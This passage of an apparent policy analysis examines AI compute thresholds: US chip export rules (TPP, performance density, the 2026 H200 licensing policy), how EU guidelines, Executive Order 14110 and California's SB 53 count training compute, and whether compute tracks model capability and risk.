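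Experts had suggested other measures, such as counting processors or including the speed of memory and of the connections between processors. The Bureau rejected them because they were hard to define or would have required companies to disclose more trade secrets. Officials had to choose between a measure that described a computer well and one that exporters could calculate easily.

The new limit took into account the clusters that China already had on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers. In *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), GAO found that the government had again failed to give Congress everything the law required. The revisions continued after the change of unit. In 2016 the Bureau raised the limit again, following another Wassenaar decision, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016).

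Adjusted peak performance was also badly suited to AI. Training a model takes a huge amount of arithmetic on short numbers, which the new formula deliberately left out. Nvidia's A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers but at most 19.5 trillion on 64-bit ones. To limit AI chips, the United States had to count operations on short numbers again.

### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

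In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) describes the purpose as limiting China's access to computing for military modernisation, including nuclear weapons, and for surveillance. The Bureau would review most licence applications under a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse them.

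The Bureau now calls its measure of a chip's speed total processing performance (TPP). It is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is handling. If a chip can work with several lengths, the highest result counts. The A100 scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, slightly above the limit of 4,800. The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but 624 × 8 gives the same score, so a chipmaker cannot lower the result by advertising a different length. Nvidia also quotes speeds twice as high for calculations that skip certain zeros, but the Bureau ignores these figures.

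According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), the 2022 rule's second condition was that it covered only chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow links can leave the chips idle.

A chip had to meet both conditions to fall under the rule, so Nvidia only had to make chips that failed to meet one of them. For China it produced the A800, which had the A100's processing speed but links of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. The H800 was likewise a version of the newer H100 with slower links than the original's 900. Both chips were legal to export even though they exceeded the limit on processing performance, the A800 with a score of 4,992 and the H800 with more than three times the limit. Engineers could make up for some of the lost link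 speed by arranging the work so that the chips exchanged less data.

In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the condition on links. According to Export Compliance Daily, it explained that some chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training AI with military applications. The new rule restricted any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, including the A800 and H800.

The Bureau also added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the limit was meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones.

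Three chips with a third of the A100's speed and area would each have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but the same density as the A100, 6.0. The 2023 rule would cover them because it restricts any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. It would not cover quarter-sized chips, which would have a TPP of 1,248, but a buyer would have to connect four of them to match one A100.

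The rule restricts two levels of chips. Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) describes the upper level as the most powerful data-centre chips and the lower level as less powerful chips that could still train large AI systems. According to *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, a law-firm summary, a chip falls into the lower level if it has a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92. The rule exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres, such as many gaming chips.

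The three best-known Nvidia chips score as follows:

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Level under the 2023 rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Upper |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Upper |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | None |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. Its TPP is 99% of 2,400, the threshold for the lower level. A chip just below 2,400 also needs an area of at least 750 square millimetres to keep its density under 3.2. The H20 uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100, with an area of 814 square millimetres.

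The rule did not limit memory speed, and the H20 can move 4 terabytes per second to and from its memory, compared with 3.35 for the H100. Memory speed matters more for running a finished model (inference) than for training one, because during inference the processors often spend more time waiting for data than calculating. The H20's TPP, which is 15% of the H100's, therefore understates its value for inference.

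One complaint about the 2022 rule was that only a small group of experts could understand it. The Bureau of Industry and Security disagreed but simplified the calculation anyway, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It still had to add a density formula and a second level of chips to close the gap that Nvidia had used.

The old problem of linked machines also remained. The 2022 rule controlled items for Chinese supercomputers, which it defined as systems with at least 100 petaflops (100,000 teraflops) of 64-bit computing, or 200 petaflops of 32-bit computing, within 41,600 cubic feet. This definition counts the combined performance of many chips, but read literally, it would not cover the same machines spread through a larger building.

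### The AI Diffusion Rule and the licensing changes of 2026

In January 2025, during its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the chip controls to most of the world. The rule let close allies buy freely and capped most other countries at 790 million TPP each through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s, with separate arrangements for approved data-centre companies. China and other countries under an American arms embargo remained under the stricter rules. Because the cap applied to each country's total TPP, a buyer would have gained nothing by replacing a few powerful chips with many weaker ones, unless the weaker chips fell below the level that required a licence.

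The rule also restricted exports of unpublished model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that two publicly available models had exceeded this threshold by April 2025, and its median forecast for the end of 2028 was 81. The Bureau could have changed the threshold, but in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement but had not issued one when Mondaq (2026), a legal news site, published a review of the controls.

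Policy on sales to China also changed several times. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence even for the H20, then said in July that it would grant such licences. On 8 December President Trump announced that companies could sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, if the government received 25% of the proceeds, according to JD Supra (2026).

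The rule that followed is in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Since 15 January, the Bureau has considered applications to export certain chips from the United States to China case by case instead of presuming denial. These chips must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, so the Bureau now counts the memory speed that earlier rules had ignored. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the scores of the two chips that the Bureau mentions by name:

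| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 6,000 |
| Upper limit for case-by-case review | 21,000 | 6,500 |

The TPP limit is 1% above the MI325X's score. The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20. Exporters still need a licence for the MI325X or the H200, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. Exporters must also show that the sales will not delay orders from American customers, and that the Chinese buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

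Under another condition, an exporter may ship China at most half as many units of a product, such as the H200, as it has shipped to customers in the United States. The Bureau's stated aim is to prevent China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The cap resembles the fixed ratios of the naval treaties, but it applies to each product separately and leaves out Chinese-made chips and everything that either country already owns, so it does not set a ratio between their total computing power.

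China may not want the chips anyway. In January, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) noted that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, had said China was rejecting the H200.

Many members of Congress want stricter controls. Mondaq reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed three bills in 2026 with overwhelming support. The AI Overwatch Act would write the restrictions on advanced chips into law. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location of exported chips, and the MATCH Act would press allies to adopt American controls on chipmaking equipment. The Senate's annual defence bill includes versions of all three. The AI Overwatch Act would matter most for the thresholds, because an administration can change a regulation more easily than a law.

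### Can a moving limit protect a lead?

Officials have long argued that a control on fast-changing technology has to change too, even if a limit that rises a thousandfold in ten years looks like a failure. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, defended the H200 decision by saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

The arithmetic supports this reply. If the best computer is 32 times as fast as the limit and both double every year, a buyer restricted to the limit stays five years behind, even though the limit rises 32-fold over those five years. The real gap in the mid-2000s was similar. IBM's fastest computer in January 2005 had a speed of 92 teraflops, or 27.6 weighted teraflops, which was 37 times the limit that the United States adopted the following year.

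Under a fixed limit, the permitted machines fall further behind every year, which can also be deliberate. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, including advanced chips. The 4,800 limit, which the Bureau introduced the next month and kept in 2023, fits that goal, while the decision to sell the H200 better fits the older goal of staying a couple of generations ahead.

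The revisions also had different causes. The MTOPS limits rose mostly because ordinary computers became faster, which is weak evidence about whether MTOPS was a good measure. The changes of 2006 and 2023 are better evidence of bad measurement. MTOPS had ranked computers wrongly before the 2006 change, and before the 2023 change the condition on links had let through chips as fast as the restricted ones. In January 2026 the government mostly kept the same measure but changed its policy on which chips could be exported.

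The stronger criticism of the MTOPS limits is that the government never said how large a lead it wanted, so neither Congress nor GAO could tell whether raising the limits preserved the lead or reduced it. The January 2026 rule has a similar weakness. The Bureau capped China's share of each product, but its explanation gives no estimate of how much computing power China already had or how much the new sales would add.

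How well a limit works also depends on what else the buyer can get. In the 1990s the parts for a cluster were sold worldwide, so controls on supercomputers could make a rival's work slower and more awkward but could not prevent it. The 2022 rule covered chipmaking equipment as well as chips, which made it harder for China to produce its own replacements. The current limits are therefore more likely to work than the MTOPS limits were, as long as Chinese factories remain behind.

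## What counts as training compute

To apply a threshold on training compute, a developer needs the total number of operations that went into a model. Unlike the speed of a chip, which an exporter can look up, this total isn't on any data sheet, so the developer has to estimate it and must first know which operations to count.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the most detailed rules and explain how the Commission applies the AI Act and its threshold of 10^25 operations. The American rules are much shorter. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) and *California SB 53* (2025), a transparency law for developers of the largest models, both set a threshold of 10^26 operations.

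### Two ways to estimate a training run

One method starts from the model. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its parameters are the numerical values that training adjusts. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about twice as much arithmetic. Training therefore needs about six operations per parameter per token:

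training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the European threshold but well under half the American one.

A token counts every time the model processes it. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so the formula uses about 10 trillion.

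The formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with the others in the same passage, which grows with the length of the passage. In a footnote, the Commission treats this work as negligible if the model has many more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the passage. Practically every language model would pass that test. The 2020 paper on scaling laws that the Commission cites for the formula uses the width of the model's layers in this test instead of the number of parameters, and that width is in the thousands. For a model with layers 16,000 values wide, the omitted work would equal the counted work in passages of about 190,000 tokens. The formula is therefore less reliable for training on very long documents than the footnote suggests.

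The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. The Commission gives the example of a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia H100s. At a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second per chip and 50% utilisation, this comes to about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

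The 50% utilisation figure is an assumption, and such assumptions can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. The Commission treats 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is "general-purpose" and so falls under a basic set of duties. Another of its examples, an image generator, took 200,000 hours on A100 chips to train. Its total is about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP at 50% utilisation, just above the threshold, but would be 7.6 × 10^22 at 35%, which is below it.

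### How far off outsiders can be

Nvidia publishes the peak speed of its chips, but outsiders usually don't know how many chips a company used for a particular model, how long they ran or how busy the company kept them. The first method is no easier, because the developers of most leading closed models, which outsiders can use but not download, don't publish parameter or token counts either.

Suppose an analyst estimates that a company trained a model on 50,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% utilisation, which would total 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. If the analyst can only be sure that the company used 30,000 to 75,000 chips for 70 to 130 days at 30% to 50% utilisation, the total could be anything from 5.4 × 10^25 to 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The upper figure is nearly eight times the lower one, and the American threshold lies between them.

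Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, grades its estimates by their likely error. It expects its "confident" figures to be within a factor of about three of the truth, its "likely" figures within ten and its "speculative" figures within about thirty. The European and American thresholds differ by only a factor of ten. The number of models above a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, is also uncertain. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, Epoch had identified at least 201 models above that level when the Commission issued its guidelines, and another 126 that might be above it.

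The number of chips a company owns limits how much compute it could have used for training, but it doesn't show how much went into any one model. American analysts had a similar problem when they estimated Soviet missile numbers from factory capacity.

### The rules compared

Developers know their own chips and data, so most of their difficulty is in deciding what to include. The three sets of rules compare as follows:

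| Question | European Commission | Executive Order 14110 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Not addressed | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data | Counted, unless the data are publicly accessible | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Training a teacher model | Not counted | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Failed experiments | Not counted | Not addressed | Not addressed |
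| Parameters that a token does not use | Not counted, because they perform no operations | Same, by implication | Same, by implication |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Every operation counts equally | No weighting by precision | No weighting by precision |
| Modification by another company | New duties above one third of the original compute | Not addressed | Unclear |
| Permitted error | 30% | None stated | None stated |

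The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions and update them regularly. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### Later training and synthetic data

In pretraining, a model learns from a very large body of general data. Fine-tuning then trains it on a smaller, selected set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

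The Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, which covers all three stages. California reaches a similar result by listing the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications".

Reinforcement learning is harder to count than the other stages because the model must generate attempts before it can train on them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on it. If the developer trains on every attempt, generation accounts for a quarter of the compute. If the developer trains on one attempt in ten, it accounts for about three quarters (20 of every 26 operations). Generating attempts contributes to the model's capabilities, so it counts under the Commission's general rule. The phrase "computing for" reinforcement learning in California's law most naturally includes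 generation too, but the law is not explicit about this. The Commission does not count the compute used to train a separate model that scores the attempts, although the scores shape the final result.

The count can also continue after release. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main pretraining run as development of the same model. A provider that starts below the threshold must track its compute throughout the model's life and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross it. However, the recital in the AI Act that explains cumulative compute refers only to work "prior to deployment", so a court could count less of the training done after release than the Commission does.

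Synthetic data is training material that a model has produced. Generating 10 trillion tokens with a 400-billion-parameter model takes 8 × 10^24 operations, at two operations per parameter per token. That is 80% of the European threshold, not counting the compute used to train on the data.

The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data if the data is not publicly accessible, including compute spent on samples that the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, all 100 count, because the developer needed all of them to find the ten. Compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data does not count. Such data may look like any other public text, so a developer who collects web pages cannot know which ones a model wrote or how large that model was. The exception is practical, but two developers could train identical models on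 identical data and report different totals.

The Commission also uses a narrower definition for models that do not pose systemic risk (its term for the risks of the most advanced models), counting only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. A developer may therefore need to calculate one total for the 10^23 threshold and a larger one for the 10^25 threshold.

SB 53 does not mention synthetic data. "Computing for the original training run" arguably includes making the data for that run, but it is equally arguable that the legislature listed the stages it wanted and left out data generation.

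### Teacher models and discarded work

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Commission counts the compute used to generate those outputs, unless they are publicly accessible, but not the compute used to train the stronger model.

Training a student model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations. If a teacher model with 400 billion parameters generated a trillion of those tokens, this adds 8 × 10^23 operations, for a total of 2 × 10^24, or a fifth of the European threshold of 10^25. If training the teacher took 5 × 10^25 operations and these also counted, the student's total would be more than five times the threshold.

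A reasonable argument for the exclusion is that, without it, a company that distilled ten small models from one large one would have to count the large run ten more times, and even a weak student model would be assigned that run's full compute. But when a developer builds a model from the parameters of existing models, for example by averaging them, the Commission does count the compute used to train those models, though it mostly excludes the compute used to train a model that supplies only outputs.

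The student model's compute total follows a clear rule but leaves out operations that the developer needed to produce the model. A warship's standard displacement also followed a clear rule, and it left out the fuel that the ship needed to move.

When the teacher model belongs to another company, the student's developer may know how many tokens it received but not how many parameters the teacher used to produce them, so it has to guess part of its own training compute.

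Developers also use compute for small-scale trials of designs, abandoned runs and repeated runs. The Commission excludes compute used for research that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", including failed experiments in generating data. It also excludes compute used to test the finished model, so a company does not increase its total by testing more thoroughly.

The distinction between a discarded sample and a discarded experiment makes sense, since only the sample was part of a selection that produced the training data. It is harder to apply to a run that fails partway through. If a company loses the last 9 days of work in a 90-day run and resumes from a saved copy, counting all the chip time gives a total 11% higher than counting only the 81 useful days. The Commission allows both estimation methods but does not say which figure is right in this case.

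A similar difference arises when developers save memory by deleting intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. The Commission excludes the repeated calculations. Repeating the entire forward calculation raises the work from six operations per parameter per token to eight, so a developer who measures everything the chips do could report a third too much.

### Sparse models and short numbers

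Many large models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. They contain many groups of parameters, called experts, and send each token to a few of them. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for any one token and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold, if we count only the parameters in use. Counting all the parameters gives 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 15 times as much and above the threshold.

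The smaller figure is correct. The European Commission offers the simple formula only for some dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. For other models, it multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass. The American texts also refer to the operations used in training, and idle parameters add none. An outsider who knows only the headline parameter count may use it in the wrong formula.

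Unlike the American export rules, the Commission's rules do not adjust for precision, the length of the numbers a chip handles. An operation on 8-bit numbers counts as much as one on 16-bit numbers, although chips perform the 8-bit operation about twice as fast.

Counting every operation equally, whatever its precision, seems to be the better rule for a threshold on models. Training a given model on a given set of data takes the same number of operations with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, though the 8-bit run finishes sooner. If operations were weighted by bit length, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would halve the total for much the same model. An outsider who estimates compute from hardware still has to know the precision, because using the 16-bit speed for an 8-bit run would wrongly halve the estimate.

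Some chips can also work with integers (whole numbers). The executive order and SB 53 count "integer or floating-point operations". The AI Act refers only to floating-point operations, and the Commission's rule on precision does not mention integers.

### When another company modifies a model

Companies often adapt models that others have trained. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model, with its own legal duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this will happen only in exceptional circumstances.

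A third of the compute originally used to train Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the one-third rule, a company could therefore use more than 10^25 FLOP to modify the model without becoming a provider, even though that much compute would put a new model over the European threshold.

The Commission uses a ratio because the compute needed to modify a model depends on the model's size. Training on an extra trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^23 operations for a model with 100 billion parameters and 6 × 10^24 for one with a trillion, so a fixed threshold would treat the same change to the two models differently. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, had a fixed threshold. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. That is 30% of the compute used to train an original model with 10^26 operations,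 which is close to the European ratio, but only 3% for an original trained with 10^27.

If a company that adapts a model neither knows nor can estimate how much compute the original took, the Commission sets the limit at a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. A company that modifies a closed model can therefore face a much lower limit than one that modifies an open model of the same size. A modification of 5 × 10^24 operations would make the company a provider if the original compute was unknown, but not if the company knew it was 3.8 × 10^25.

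The new provider of a modified model only has to document its own changes, unless the original model posed systemic risk. In that case, it takes on all the duties for systemic-risk models, including notifying the Commission. The Commission expects few modifications to exceed the one-third threshold at present and describes the rule as mainly meant for the future.

The one-third rule does not fit well with the rule on inherited parameters. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^24 operations and another company adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold for systemic risk. But the modification used only 22% as much compute as the original model, so the second company does not become a provider under the one-third rule. The original model is also still below the threshold. The Commission does not explain who, if anyone, would owe the additional duties for the modified model.

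SB 53 has a similar problem. It counts the original training run and the changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", which suggests that compute from every stage of a model's training counts. But it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25, the model is over the threshold under the first wording, but neither company has used that much compute itself.

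### A model near the threshold

A hypothetical model shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Pretraining its 400 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10^25 operations, and reinforcement learning takes another 3 × 10^25. Some of the pretraining data is private synthetic data, which takes a further 3 × 10^25 operations to generate.

| Stages counted | Total (FLOP) | Share of 10^26 |
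|---|---:|---:|
| Pretraining | 4.8 × 10^25 | 48% |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning | 7.8 × 10^25 | 78% |
| Pretraining and synthetic data | 7.8 × 10^25 | 78% |
| All three | 1.08 × 10^26 | 108% |

The model crosses 10^26 operations only if all three stages count. The Commission would count them all, but its threshold is ten times lower, so pretraining alone puts the model far above it. In California, the result depends on whether the compute used to generate synthetic data counts, and the law does not mention synthetic data. The executive order gave no guidance on any of the stages.

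The total also depends on whether discarded samples count. At two operations per parameter per token, 3 × 10^25 operations would produce 37.5 trillion tokens. If the developer used only a tenth of those tokens and counted only the operations that generated them, the synthetic data would add 3 × 10^24 operations. The total would be 8.1 × 10^25, below the American threshold.

The European Commission asks for an estimate that, in the provider's best judgement, is accurate to within 30%. It also asks for two significant digits, which is more precision than that margin supports. The developer of the invented model would report 1.1 × 10^26, but the true total could be from 7.7 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. A provider must also describe its method and document its assumptions.

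A model with estimated training compute between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 operations could actually be above or below the European threshold. The Commission goes by the estimate, so a provider that expects to use 9 × 10^24 operations has to monitor its compute but does not yet have to notify anyone. SB 53 and the executive order state no margin of error, so read literally, they treat 1.01 × 10^26 and 0.99 × 10^26 operations differently, although few developers could tell the two apart in advance.

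Heim and Koessler's argument that small errors matter little still holds for most models. The uncertain range around the European threshold represents less than six months of growth at the fourfold annual rate they reported. But disagreements about what to include can change the total by more than the permitted error. In the invented case, including synthetic data raises the total by 38%, and including both later stages brings it to more than twice the figure for pretraining alone.

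### Can a standard definition fix this?

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, objected in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that governments were writing FLOP into law without a standard definition of what to count. As a result, two developers could honestly report different totals for the same work.

The usual reply is that accounting standards can solve this. A company's profit also depends on conventions, such as how many years to spread a machine's cost over, and investors can compare profits because companies follow the same conventions. Regulators could likewise publish a list of what to count as training compute, with formulas and worked examples.

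The Commission has largely done this. Its guidelines, issued less than a year after the AI Act came into force, settle most of the questions a developer would ask about an ordinary training run. Hooker's objection was therefore right about the laws of 2023 and 2024 but is much weaker against the current European rules. It still applies to SB 53, which became law two months after the guidelines but has only one sentence on which compute to include.

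The Commission says its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves. Its guidelines are not legally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. Governments can also adopt different standards, so a company may have one compute total under EU rules and another under California's, much as the British and American navies once measured their battleships in different tons.

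A definition also cannot supply the missing information. Financial accounts are useful partly because auditors can examine the records behind them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on companies' self-reported compute figures, and that none had an independent technical way to check them. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers that break the rules, which gives them a reason to count carefully but does not give the Commission its own way to measure compute.

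By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the state's definition of a frontier model. It has to consider how simple the definition is to apply, whether developers can tell in advance that it will cover them, and whether anyone else can verify that they are covered.

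## Does training compute track capability and risk?

Counting operations helps a regulator only if the total is related to danger. Heim and Koessler make the fullest case that it is. Their argument has five premises:

- Models trained with more compute are generally more capable.
- More capable models generally pose more risk to society.
- Developers can estimate compute before training starts, and outsiders can check it.
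- Compute is expensive, so a high threshold covers only a few rich developers.
- Measures that track risk more closely, such as tests of what a model can do, are slower and harder to use.

They conclude only that compute is currently the best way to pick out the general-purpose models that deserve further scrutiny. They think most AI rules should not depend on compute at all, because a small model can also infringe copyright or discriminate against job applicants.

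Sara Hooker rejects the first two premises as well as the loose definitions of FLOP. According to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that much of a model's capability comes from how people use it after training. Heim and Koessler reply that this criticism misjudges the limited role that thresholds can and should have.

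### From compute to capability

The belief that compute makes models better rests on scaling laws. In 2020 a team led by Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who later helped to found Anthropic, found that a language model's loss falls smoothly as training compute grows. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen. The relationship has the form

loss = a × compute^(−b)

where a and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. The team put b at about 0.05 for compute, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. Each further cut of 11% costs ten times as much as the last.

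A lower loss does not show which abilities a model has gained. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives the loss of the company's models on one set of test data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in writing. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. A regulator who sets a compute threshold years ahead is even less able to predict which abilities models above it will have.

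Developers can also make a model more capable without reducing its loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on an index of capabilities that Anthropic uses internally. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the figures:

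| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3, which were trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, scored far above GPT-4o with almost the same loss. The scores of three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet rose less, from 130 to 133 and then 140, with hardly any change in loss.

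A threshold on pretraining compute could have covered GPT-4.5 and left out o3, a more capable model. GPT-4.5 took about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, and had the lowest loss in the table, but it scored 12 points below o3.

Heim and Koessler had considered this possibility in 2024. They cited estimates that improvements made after pretraining can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute, and suggested that regulators might set thresholds about ten times lower to leave a margin. But they thought such improvements were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. They also recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because later training usually used only about 1% as much, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. The results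 for o3 fit their range of 5 to 20 but fit much less well with this recommendation, since the later stage reversed the ranking of the two models.

GPT-5, OpenAI's next major model after GPT-4.5, used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, according to Epoch AI estimates in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. The article says this happened because OpenAI did not have enough chips for a much larger run and because researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had already warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that more advanced AI would come from larger pretraining runs.

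Pretraining then became important again. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi interprets OpenAI's figures as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and large improvements from GPT-5.3 onwards. Pachocki attributes the steep fall in loss during 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. Compute therefore still improves models, but for almost three years it was a poor guide to which OpenAI model was most capable.

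### When the same performance needs less compute

Algorithmic efficiency improves when researchers find model designs and training methods that reach the same performance with less compute. Forecasters often assume that it triples every year. At that rate, performance that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 FLOP in about 2.1 years (log(10) ÷ log(3)).

The best-documented recent measurement comes from a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on the same hardware. Volunteers cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes in spring 2026, a 33-fold improvement, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. That averages between five- and sixfold a year.

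This probably overstates the progress on large models. The contest measures time, so an entrant can win by keeping the chips busier without saving any operations. Methods that help a tiny model on one task may also fail on a large one. The table shows how much the rate matters, starting from a model that needs 10^26 FLOP now:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Compute needed after three years |
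|---|---:|---:|
| 2 times | 3.3 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | 2.1 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 5.7 times, as in the contest | 1.3 | 5.3 × 10^23 |

At the two faster rates, a model that just reaches the American threshold today would be matched in capability within three years by one below the European threshold.

Chips also get cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a training run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost $35 million 2.1 years later with the same methods, and $3.5 million with methods ten times as efficient.

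Researchers disagree about where the gains come from. Gundlach and colleagues tested six well-known techniques. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, objects that the field has produced more than 40, and that one of those left out, a training method called Muon, roughly doubles efficiency by itself. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, the podcaster Dwarkesh argues that most of the improvement has come from more and better data, and from the compute developers spend producing it.

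A better algorithm lowers the number of operations needed to reach a given capability, but better data may raise the number counted towards a threshold if the rules include the generation of synthetic data. Dwarkesh says competitors can easily distil such data from a model's public outputs, and thinks this explains why open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. A company that catches up this way does not have to count the compute used to train the original model.

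Heim and Koessler accept that efficiency gains weaken the link between a fixed compute threshold and a level of capability, though they expected the change to be gradual. They distinguish it from evasion, because a developer who cuts compute without a better method still gets a worse model. But a model that falls below the threshold is exempt from the legal duties whether its developer found a more efficient method or set out to avoid those duties.

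### From capability to risk

Heim and Koessler give two reasons to expect more capable models to be more dangerous. People can misuse them for more harmful purposes, and will rely on them more, so failures will do more damage. They also note that more capable models can be more accurate and harder to trick, which could make them safer. In 2024 there were no data to show which effect was larger.

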